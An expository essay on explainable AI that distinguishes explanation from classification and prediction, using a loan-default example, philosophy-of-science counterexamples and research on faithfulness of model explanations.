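# Explanation as an objective for AI systems, and how it differs from classification and prediction

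## Labelling, predicting and giving reasons as three different tasks

For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, explanation means saying why it produced a particular output. Classification means assigning an input to one of a set of categories, and prediction means estimating something not yet observed from the available information. Research on explanation is called explainable AI (XAI). Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, trace the field to the expert systems of early AI research, which applied rules taken from human specialists. They connect its revival to machine learning, which has produced systems that perform impressively but that people struggle to trace or verify.

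Explanation is often considered the hardest of the three tasks. That may be true, but judging it requires knowing what counts as success at each task. For classification and prediction, success is fairly simple to define.

### A loan application

An applicant uploads a document to an online lender. The lender's system performs classification when it labels the document a payslip and not, say, a bank statement. It performs prediction when it uses the payslip and the application form to estimate a probability of 0.60 that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. If the lender refuses the loan and the applicant asks why, answering that question is explanation.

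Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, point out that even calibrated probabilities (ones that match how often the event really happens) do not prescribe an action until somebody specifies the costs. Suppose the lender gains £1,000 when a borrower repays and loses £5,000 when a borrower defaults. At a 0.60 chance of default, lending to this applicant would lose £2,600 on average (0.40 × 1,000 − 0.60 × 5,000), and the lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default exceeds one in six. If a default cost only £500, the same 0.60 would justify making the loan, with an average gain of £100. The lender can therefore explain part of a refusal by stating its own policy on costs, but the difficult part is explaining how the system arrived at 0.60.

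### What the system contains

The core of such a system is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Each piece of information in the input, such as the applicant's income or the length of the loan, is an input feature. A model also contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them on past examples so that the outputs come closer to the recorded answers. A loss function is the formula that turns each error into a number, where lower is better. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats parameters as part of the model, and a prompt or a database that the model consults as part of the system around it. By the same reasoning, the one-in-six cut-off is part of the lender's system but not of its model.

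Many current models are neural networks. John Launchbury, then an office director at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, called them "spreadsheets on steroids" in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The first layer takes in numbers, each later layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer produces the answer. Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* describes how a network is trained to recognise pets. The strengths of the connections between layers, called weights, start out random. The training algorithm feeds in a photo that a person has labelled "cat", compares the network's answer with the label, and works backward through the layers, changing each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with photo after photo,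 and Launchbury mentions 50,000 or 100,000 rounds.

The weights normally stay fixed after training, but each new applicant produces a new set of activations, which the glossary in *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as the values that flow through the network on a given input. Researchers on explanation mostly use "activation" to mean the list of numbers that one internal layer computes while the network processes one input.

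An engineer at the lender can print every weight and activation behind the 0.60, but an applicant who asked for reasons would find only pages of decimals in the printout. Sheh and Monteath allow that such a printout is, in a sense, an explanation drawn from the decision process itself, but they add that for all but the most trivial problems, nobody could understand it.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Today's chat systems are language models further trained to follow instructions. Many of them write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. It reads like a person working through a problem. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) observes that the researchers who popularised the term left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", although their title suggests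 that it is.

A lender could use one language model for all three tasks, and would then receive the label, the probability and the reason in the same fluent prose. Sosa and Betancourt see a particular danger in this, because a single interface can present answers to quite different questions with similar confidence and style. The similar presentation makes it hard to see that the three outputs differ greatly in what anyone can check.

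### Scoring a label and a forecast

A clerk has looked at the payslip and recorded what it is. That record is the ground truth, the correct answer against which the lender scores the model's output. A standard loss function for classification takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave "payslip" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1 and zero at 1, so the function penalises confident mistakes heavily. Language models learn from the same formula, with the token that actually came next in the text as the correct label.

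The default forecast can't be scored until the applicant defaults or repays. Its squared error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with default coded as 1 and repayment as 0. For the forecast of 0.60, the squared error is (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 if the applicant defaults and (0 − 0.60)² = 0.36 if the applicant repays.

One loan cannot show whether 0.60 was a good forecast, since a 0.60 chance allows for either outcome. Many loans can. Let p be the share of similar applicants who default and q the forecast that the model gives each of them. The average cost is then

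p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast, and the term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the average squared error is lowest when the forecast matches the true rate. If 60 in 100 such applicants default, a forecast of 0.60 has an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a vaguer forecast of 0.50 and 0.33 for an overconfident 0.90. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasting the true rate gives the best average score. Squared error is proper, which is why training on it pushes a model towards the true probabilities.

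Both calculations fit a general form given by Sosa and Betancourt: among the available functions f, choose the one that minimises the expected value of ℓ(Y, f(X)). X is the input features, f(X) is the model's output, Y is the recorded answer and ℓ is the loss.

The template needs a Y, and even in prediction some are missing. The applicant in the example never received a loan, so nobody will learn whether they would have defaulted. The lender can score its forecasts only on people it lent to, who may differ from those it refused. Sosa and Betancourt, discussing missing survey answers, make the general point that no method of filling gaps turns an unobserved outcome into an observed one. This is a weakness of credit models, but lenders still observe outcomes for large numbers of accepted borrowers, and nobody has to argue about what those outcomes were.

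AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, used such a record of about 396,000 loans that the American platform LendingClub issued between 2007 and 2016, each marked as repaid or defaulted. They trained LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on 80% of the loans. They also gave 21 features of each remaining loan to three small language models that had not been trained on the task, and asked for the probability of full repayment. Their main measure was the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one, which is 0.50 for pure guessing. LightGBM scored 0.73, and the language models scored 0.67, 0.65 and 0.61. Newer models have long overtaken those three, so the scores are no guide to what a lender could get now. But the comparison leaves little room for dispute, because anyone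 with the same file can repeat it.

### One task or two?

A statistician may object that labelling and forecasting are one task. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, divide the work of data science into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Counterfactual prediction estimates what would have happened had the world been different. They count classifiers as prediction, because a classifier maps inputs to outputs like any other predictive model. Their examples of prediction include credit rating and an algorithm that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, developed after 54 ophthalmologists had classified more than 120,000 images.

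Labelling and predicting share a mathematical template, but in practice they differ in where the ground truth comes from. A clerk can check the label on a payslip today by looking at the document, and if two clerks disagree, a third can look. To find out whether a borrower defaults, the lender has to wait.

The more important reason to treat explanation as a third task is that it doesn't fit the pattern of mapping inputs to outputs. Hernán and colleagues list what a computer needs to take over a mapping task: a large dataset of inputs and outputs, an algorithm that connects them, and a performance metric, often based on a gold standard. The lender has all three for labelling payslips and, with gaps, for predicting defaults. For giving reasons, it has an algorithm, since a language model can generate any number of them, but very little in the way of a dataset or metric.

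### No column for reasons

AlMarri and colleagues prompted language models for a probability and a brief explanation. The LendingClub data record whether each borrower repaid, but not why a model would assign that borrower a particular probability. The researchers therefore treated the models' explanations as "unverified rationales" and looked for something else to compare them with.

AlMarri and colleagues chose SHAP, a method that changes the input features, measures how the output changes, and scores each feature's contribution to the result. In a separate prompt, they had asked each model whether a given feature helps repayment, hurts it or makes no difference. The answers often agreed with SHAP. However, the language model Gemma answered that a high ratio of debt to income counts against the borrower, while its SHAP scores suggested that high ratios were raising its estimates of repayment.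 AlMarri and colleagues sensibly treat the mismatch as a warning about the model's own account, but SHAP is also an estimate, and here it relied on a sample of 250 loans and an approximation chosen to reduce computation. The mismatch shows that at least one of the two accounts is wrong, but it doesn't provide the equivalent of the clerk's record.

In the template, X is the application and f(X) is now a sentence such as "your debts are high for your income", but it is unclear what should take the place of Y. The lender could ask an experienced loan officer to write down a reason for refusing the same applicant, but that would explain the officer's decision, not the system's. Asking customers which sentences they find convincing would only show what convinces them. Retraining the model may also change the true reason for the refusal, while it doesn't change whether a document is a payslip or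 whether the borrower defaults. Sheh and Monteath note that infinitely many explanations can fit a single decision and that only one matches the process behind it. In most cases nobody has a record of which one that is.

### Reasons in the world and reasons in the system

The word "why" is also ambiguous. An economist who asks why people default wants to know about job losses, illness or interest rates, and the answer does not depend on any lender's software. The refused applicant wants to know what happened inside one particular system. Sheh and Monteath call the economist's kind of explanation "outward-looking". Their example is a company's bankruptcy, for which there may be good theories but never a certain answer.

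An accurate explanation of a model's prediction can be a wrong explanation of the outcome it predicts. In the LendingClub experiment, LightGBM tended to give loans with higher interest rates a better chance of repayment, other features being equal, while all three language models did the opposite. This may well be an accurate description of how LightGBM used interest rates. Perhaps the lender's own risk grade, another of the features, already accounted for the added risk that a high rate usually indicates. As an explanation of borrowers' behaviour, though, it would mean that charging people more makes them more likely to repay, which seems unlikely. A model can also refuse an applicant for a foolish reason when that person would have defaulted for an ordinary one.

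Some statisticians use "explanation" to mean estimating causal effects. Hernán and colleagues think this is misleading, because a randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Sosa and Betancourt also list explanation and causal inference as separate tasks. These writers are discussing explanations of things in the world, whereas in explainable AI the word normally refers to explanations of the AI system itself.

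### DARPA's three waves

The popular version of the threefold division comes from DARPA, and it mixes these meanings. According to Galois' *The Trajectory of AI*, Launchbury began speaking of "Three Waves of AI" in 2015, partly to put his office's research programmes into context. The first wave was handcrafted knowledge, the second was statistical learning, and the third, still to come, was contextual adaptation. Other officials gave each wave a verb. In *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Highnam (2018) uses "describe" for the 1960s to the 1980s, "recognize" for the 1990s onward, and "explain" for the emerging wave. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* uses "predict" instead of "recognize".

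The verbs do not match the lender's three tasks, because they name successive waves in the history of technique, whereas a lender may want all three tasks from the same software at once. "Describe" meant that experts wrote down what they knew as rules for a computer to apply, and DARPA's standing example is tax-preparation software. Such a program does not learn from experience how to label things, and because people can read its rules, it is closer to explanation than much of what came later. Classification and prediction both belong to the second wave, which Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*, credits with "nuanced classification and prediction capabilities".

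DARPA hoped that third-wave systems would be able to explain their classifications, which Launchbury illustrated with a picture of a cat. A second-wave system could at most report that "cat" had the highest calculated probability, whereas a third-wave system would point to the ears, paws and fur. DARPA also expected third-wave systems to learn from one or two examples instead of tens of thousands, by using a model of how the examples are produced. For handwritten digits, the case Launchbury used, this meant a model of how the hand moves across the page.

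The list of ears, paws and fur is a good explanation of why an animal is a cat, but it may not explain why the system labelled it one. A system could produce the list without having used any of those features. Gunning's slides contain both kinds of explanation. The third wave was to build "explanatory models for classes of real world phenomena", and one DARPA programme, Big Mechanism, set out to assemble causal models of cell biology from published papers. The agency's XAI programme, by contrast, was meant to let a user ask the machine "Why did you do that?" DARPA seems to have hoped that a system with a good model of the world would also be able to explain its own decisions.

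DARPA (2018) announced more than $2 billion for new and existing programmes under the name AI Next. One reason it gave was that second-wave systems could not explain their results to users. In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) told a US Senate subcommittee that the XAI programme would develop systems that can explain their decisions accurately and in a form that makes sense to people, while keeping a high level of predictive accuracy. But Highnam said the "real breakthrough" would be common sense, which would make machines colleagues instead of tools.

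DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page now marks the campaign as complete. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the XAI teams, found in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain. They also found that people formed wildly wrong ideas of how an AI works and held on to them. In July 2025, Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* still placed the field in the second wave of DARPA's scheme.

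Language models can reasonably be placed in DARPA's second wave of AI because they learn by statistical prediction from enormous amounts of text. But their abilities no longer fit that category. They hold conversations and pick up a new task from a handful of examples, which DARPA had expected only from the third wave, along with the ability to explain. A current model that has labelled a picture "cat" will readily mention the ears and the fur when a user asks for reasons, but its training to predict the next token does not guarantee that those features had any part in producing the label.

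## Why accurate prediction does not supply an explanation

An influential view in the philosophy of science implies that a proper prediction of an event also explains it. If that were right, the lender's default model might come close to explaining why people default, and nobody would need to treat explanation as a separate task. The view concerns explanations of events in the world, such as defaults and storms, but it is a natural starting point for arguing that accurate predictions also supply reasons.

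### One logical form for both

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, by the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), gives the classic account of explanation. It opens with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly and then rises. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass. The explanation combines particular conditions (a glass tube partly full of mercury, hot water) with general laws about how the materials expand and conduct heat. Together these logically entail the drop and the rise. Besides this entailment, Hempel and Oppenheim required that the laws be necessary to the derivation, that the premises be testable by experience, and that the premises be true.

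Someone who assembled the same premises before dipping the thermometer would have made a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim held that the difference between explanation and prediction is only "of a pragmatic character" and depends on whether people already know that the event has happened. They added that an explanation is not fully adequate unless people could have used it to predict the event. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out" fails this test, because no one could have foreseen the accident from the burst tyre alone.

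In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate that followed, Salmon separates the claim that every explanation could have been a prediction from the claim that every nonstatistical scientific prediction is an explanation. The second claim is the more tempting one because machine learning produces so many predictions. A default model would not meet even Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements for an explanation, since it contains learned correlations and no true general laws. The standard counterexamples are a stronger objection because they meet those requirements and still explain nothing.

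### The barometer and the flagpole

Suppose it were a law that a storm follows whenever a working barometer drops sharply. That law and a sharp drop today would entail a storm. But the drop would not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both.

Salmon credits the flagpole example to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 10 ÷ tan 30° = 17.3 metres. The height of the pole, the position of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain the length of the shadow. We can also calculate the pole's height from the shadow, since 17.3 × tan 30° = 10, but the length of the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

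A third case resembles machine learning more closely. Long before Newton, sailors knew from experience how the tides varied with the position and phase of the moon, and they used this reliable pattern to forecast high water. They did not know why the pattern held, and Newton later supplied the causal explanation.

Critics also attacked the claim that every explanation could have been a prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed to evolutionary biology, which explains how species came to be as they are although nobody could have forecast them. His objection is a reason not to judge explanations by forecasts alone. But the barometer example is what shows that accurate prediction does not supply an explanation, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining why it occurs.

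### What causal accounts add

Salmon's diagnosis was that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. This diagnosis needs a definite meaning of "causes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) attributes one widely used definition to the philosopher James Woodward: C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C, as in a well-run randomised experiment. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not bring a storm. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but planting a hedge across the shadow does not change the pole.

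On this account, an explanation has to let people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The relationship it describes holds only over some range of interventions. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it so far that it breaks. The wider the range, the more of these questions people can answer.

Even an accurate predictor with plenty of data need not find the causes of what it predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* explains that different causal structures can produce identical statistics. Suppose we have records of air pressure, barometer readings and storms. In the true structure, pressure causes both the readings and the storms. In a false one, the readings cause the pressure, which causes the storms. Both structures imply that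 low readings and storms go together, and that the reading adds nothing to the forecast for anyone who already knows the pressure. A model that fits one structure therefore fits the other equally well, and more records of the same kind can't separate them. Moving the barometer's needle by hand would separate them, because this would change the pressure only if the false structure were correct.

Some philosophers argue that some explanations, such as some in mathematics, cite no causes. Even if they are right, a barometer reading does not explain the storm it predicts.

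### When a wrong model predicts better

A forecast can therefore succeed without explaining. The statistician Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, makes the stronger point that aiming for the best forecast can lead away from the truth. The argument starts from a standard way of splitting up a model's expected squared error on a new case:

expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂(x)).

Y is the outcome and f̂(x) is a fitted model's prediction for a case with features x. Var(Y) is irreducible noise, the variation in outcomes among cases with identical features. For the lender, it is the p(1 − p) that no forecast could remove. Bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the average prediction the model would make if refitted to many different samples. The last term, estimation variance, measures how much the prediction would vary across those samples.

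A researcher testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, because bias means the model misdescribes the process being studied, while a forecaster wants the lowest total error, even if that means accepting more bias.

An invented example shows how the aims of explanation and prediction can conflict. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of 18 factors plus noise with a variance of 1, and a researcher has only 20 past cases from which to estimate the weights. In this kind of regression, the average estimation variance is the noise variance times the number of weights, divided by the number of cases. The expected error is the sum of the noise variance, the squared bias and the estimation variance. The true model, with all 18 factors, has no bias but an estimation variance of 18/20 = 0.9, so its expected error is 1 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.9. Now suppose a rival model wrongly omits eight of the factors,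 which adds a squared bias of 0.2 but lowers the estimation variance to 10/20 = 0.5. Its expected error is 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.7, so it predicts better than the true model even though it is wrong about what produces the outcome.

Shmueli gives the general condition for regressions of this type. Leaving out q real factors improves the forecasts when q times the noise variance exceeds the total squared bias that the omission causes across the sample. In the invented case that is 8 against 20 × 0.2 = 4. The condition tends to hold when:

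- the data are very noisy;
- the omitted factors have small effects;
- the factors are highly correlated, so that those kept can stand in for those dropped;
- the sample is small, or the omitted factors hardly vary within it.

With enough data, the result reverses. If the researcher has 200 cases instead of 20, all else equal, the true model scores 1 + 0 + 0.09 = 1.09 and its rival scores 1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.25. This limits how far the argument applies to modern AI, which often has enormous datasets. Del Giudice (2024) adds in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* that the trade-off between bias and variance is sharpest in models with fewer parameters than training examples. Far larger models, including many neural networks, can often achieve both low bias and low variance. According to Del Giudice, they may then represent the process quite faithfully, but in a form so convoluted that people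 can learn little from it.

### Many equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman described another obstacle in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Suppose a researcher wants the best regression that uses five of 30 candidate variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five. Breiman observed that many of the resulting equations usually fit within 1% of the best one, but that each implies a different set of important variables. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same events.

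A researcher could choose the model that predicts slightly better than the others, but a different model might well have come out ahead in a slightly different sample. Del Giudice notes that a model may also include a variable for reasons unrelated to its causal role, for instance because researchers happened to measure it with less error than the others.

Imagine that the lender trains two models that forecast defaults equally well, one relying mainly on income and the other on rent. As theories of why people default they compete, and the repayment record does not choose between them. For the refused applicant, the true reason for the refusal depends on which of the two the lender happened to install. The accuracy figure would be the same either way, so it can't reveal that reason. (Several explanations can also fit one and the same model, which is a separate difficulty.)

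### Asthma and pneumonia

A medical case shows what can go wrong when someone acts on an accurate prediction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, scoring 0.86 on the ranking measure that AlMarri and colleagues used for loans, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

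Another team working on the same data had trained a system that produces readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was genuine. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The project's researchers concluded that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and they worried about others that nobody had spotted. They recommended the less accurate logistic regression for use on patients. (Caruana and colleagues later offered additive models, which add up a separate readable contribution from each feature, as a way to avoid that sacrifice.)

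The rule correctly predicted who would die under the hospitals' existing practice. But using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people, because the asthmatics' low death rate depended on intensive care that they would not have received at home. Testing the network on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care. The doctors noticed it because they could read the rule and already knew that asthma is dangerous. They might well have missed a similar problem if the pattern had involved an obscure blood test.

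### Orbits without forces

In medicine, researchers rarely have a full causal explanation to compare a model against. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies planetary motion, where the explanation is known. The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting a sun and recorded their positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million sequences. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

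Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. Under that law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet, supplying the true force for 1% of the data on our solar system, but its predictions were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best reproduces a set of numbers, to its outputs. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One formula used the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass and left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses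 and relative positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the method could find it.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb. Their firmest finding is the narrower one that predicting orbits almost perfectly did not enable the network to work out forces. Its failure at this new task does not show how it had been predicting the orbits.

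*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines how the original network represented space. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate bins, with no indication of which bins were neighbours, and its internal map of space was still badly distorted after training. Without an accurate representation of the distance between two bodies, it was unlikely to recover a law that depends on distance.

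Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on simplified orbits with ordinary continuous coordinates, varying how many past positions each network could use. They then checked which physical quantities they could read from the activations with a simple linear formula. Networks that used 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the forces less well, at about 0.9. Networks that used only two past positions encoded the forces better, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first result Keplerian and the second Newtonian. Johannes Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well, but he couldn't explain why they moved that way, as Newton later did.

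The networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues think this is because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating from the last two points. Anyone choosing a network by its prediction error would therefore have picked one that fits Kepler's ellipses over one that computes Newton's forces. The experiment shows that a general-purpose network can come to encode forces, but the researchers had to use what they already knew to guide it. They limited it to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, and they knew which formula to look for in the activations. Finding a quantity in the activations also doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

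### The case for putting prediction first

Breiman and others have argued that science should pay more attention to prediction, and the record of explanatory models supports them. Researchers often fit a theory to their data and treat a close fit as evidence of predictive power, without testing the theory on new cases. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those did proper predictive modelling or testing. In finance, some of the best-known models of market returns became well regarded because they fit past data, but they have performed very poorly in practice.

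Causal models in psychology tend to overfit, meaning that they fit chance features of one sample and then fail on the next. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) therefore argued that psychologists should set aside their preoccupation with elegant causal theories and make prediction on new data the main benchmark of success.

Testing predictions is useful even to someone who cares only about explanation. A causal story can survive for decades because nobody has exposed it to a test it might fail, and a forecast is such a test. Shmueli also suggests using an accurate but opaque model as a benchmark. If a theory predicts nearly as well as the best opaque model, there is probably little left to discover with the data at hand. If it predicts much worse, it is missing something that the data contain. Shmueli quotes Breiman's advice to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

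The two camps partly agree. Yarkoni and Westfall themselves wrote that a biased and psychologically implausible model can often predict better than one closer to the real mechanism, as the comparison of 1.7 with 1.9 illustrates. Breiman drew attention to the many models that can be equally accurate. They disagree about what can be concluded from accurate predictions. Breiman held that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the process behind the data. Shmueli sides with the earlier researchers Hagerty and Srinivasan, who denied that better predictions show a model to be "truer".

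Breiman's principle works best for rejecting models. If a theory keeps failing on new data, there is little reason to think it describes the process, unless the outcome is mostly noise and nothing could predict it well. Hagerty and Srinivasan seem to be right that predicting well does not show that a model describes the process, since the barometer, the asthma rule and the ellipse-fitting network all predict well. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. An insurer estimating next year's pneumonia deaths can safely use the asthma rule as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics as they do now. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs to know why the rule holds.

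## What would make an explanation correct

A lender might try to train its system to give better reasons as it trains it to forecast, by minimising a loss function. That function would have to assign a lower loss to correct explanations than to incorrect ones.

### Trying to write the loss function

Let x be an application, m the default model, q the question the applicant asks and e the explanation that the system gives in reply. The obvious candidate is

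ℓ(e*(x, m, q), e),

where e* is the correct explanation and ℓ measures how far e falls from it. When the task is labelling a payslip, the clerk's record takes the place of e*.

Nobody has observed e* for explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot supply it by judging explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. They also warn against treating human-written reasons as the correct answers, because those reasons describe what the model should have done, and an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

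The correct explanation also differs from model to model. Many explanations that are correct for the lender's income model would be wrong for its rent model, even where the two models give the same forecast.

When a single network produces both the forecast and the explanation, as a language model can, a change to the weights that improves the explanation may also change the computation behind the forecast, and with it e*. The loss can then fall because the explanation has become more accurate, or because the network has started to decide in the way it describes. The second change might be welcome, but it could also make the forecasts worse.

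Even a model that everyone understands has no single e*, because the correct explanation depends on the question being asked. Suppose the lender's only rule is to refuse anyone who has high debts or a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both. If the applicant asks which fact made the difference, the answer is neither, because the lender would still have refused them with only one. If they ask which fact was enough for a refusal, the answer is either, and if they ask what would have to change, the answer is both.

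Once the question is fixed, an explanation can be proved correct. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) works with formal explanations, which name a set of features that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. For the applicant above, high debts alone would be such a set. But the proof has to cover every combination of values, even absurd ones such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, which makes the explanations needlessly long. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) includes the missing details in its definition of an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of some target group understand a given thing, in a given context and for a given goal. The definition is a good list of what the lender would have to specify, but it leaves open how to prove correctness for a large neural network.

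### Causes and justifications

Suppose the system refuses an applicant with high debts and gives the debts as its reason. An engineer then finds that halving the debts on the form leaves the forecast at 0.60, while changing the postcode lowers it to 0.10. The postcode is a cause, because it helped produce the output. The debts are a justification, meaning they would support the refusal whether or not the system used them. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) likewise warns against confusing an accurate account of a model's decision with a sound argument for the right answer.

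A justification can be correct by its own standard. The lender can check whether the debts are high and whether people with high debts default more often. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, because a reader can check every step without knowing how its author came to believe the theorem. A justification may be enough for an applicant who only wants to know whether the refusal was reasonable. But it is worse than nothing for an applicant who suspects discrimination by neighbourhood, because it hides the cause of the refusal.

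Everyday explanation mixes the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists teaching, assigning blame, justification and persuasion among its purposes, and treats the pursuit of convincing AI explanations as an ethical issue. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) argues that coherence is a more realistic standard than correctness, since people accept explanations from one another without any guarantee that they are correct. Under that standard, a contradiction is a reason to ask further questions. This seems right for a conversation between colleagues, but the refused applicant usually has only a letter, and "your debts are high" is coherent with everything in it even if debt wasn't the reason for the refusal.

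### Four standards for an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg separated two standards that researchers had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then comments on another model's decisions. Its comments will probably sound convincing, but nothing ties them to how the other model decided. For a judge using a model that predicts reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst outcome.

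Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets an observer predict what the system will do on other inputs. Researchers can measure it by showing people an input and an explanation and asking them to guess the output. An explanation can pass this test without being faithful. For example, if rents closely follow postcodes, the explanation "the system refuses people with low rents" might let an observer predict nearly every decision of a system that reads only the postcode.

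The reverse case is a complete list of a network's weights and calculations. Such a list is entirely faithful, but no person could use it to predict anything. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that the list still explains the network's output, and that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that nobody can verify which of many equivalent settings of the weights produced the output. That objection looks weak for a lender that has the weights on file. His stronger objection is that the layers mix the inputs so thoroughly that, even with every weight in view, it is unclear what any weight means in terms of income or debts.

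An explanation is useful if it helps someone do a task, which researchers can test by comparing how people perform with and without it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlighting never shows what the model based its answer on. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the opposite example, a counterfactual that is perfectly faithful but involves a change of age or race. A loan applicant can't act on "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger", though a discrimination lawyer might find it very useful.

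Of the four, faithfulness is the one that e* was supposed to capture, and the only one that researchers cannot measure directly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on three assumptions:

- two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way;
- a model that gives similar outputs on similar inputs is reasoning similarly;
- the parts of an input contribute independently of one another.

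The lender's income model and rent model violate the first assumption whenever their forecasts agree, and the rule about debts or missed payments violates the third. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation simpler than the model would be strictly faithful. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

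### Two kinds of ground truth

Some researchers think faithfulness to the model is the wrong target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method should assign importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the real outcome. They are concerned about suppressor variables, which carry no information about the outcome but help a model remove noise from another feature that does.

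One of their examples uses age and blood pressure. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure by 20 points, a healthy person's reading is 100 plus half their age, and the disease is equally common at every age. A 60-year-old with the disease then has a reading of 100 + 30 + 20 = 150. A good model subtracts 130, the healthy level for that age, and the remaining 20 points reveal the disease. The model needs the patient's age to do this, even though age alone doesn't help predict who is ill.

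Is age a reason for the diagnosis? The age entered affects the output, since if a clerk types 40 instead of 60, the model subtracts 120 and gets 30 instead of 20. But if the patient really were 40, the reading would be 140 and the model would still get 20. Haufe and colleagues report that SHAP and many other popular methods assign importance to suppressors, such as age in this example. A doctor who saw "age" near the top of the list might wrongly conclude that the disease depends on age or that the model is faulty.

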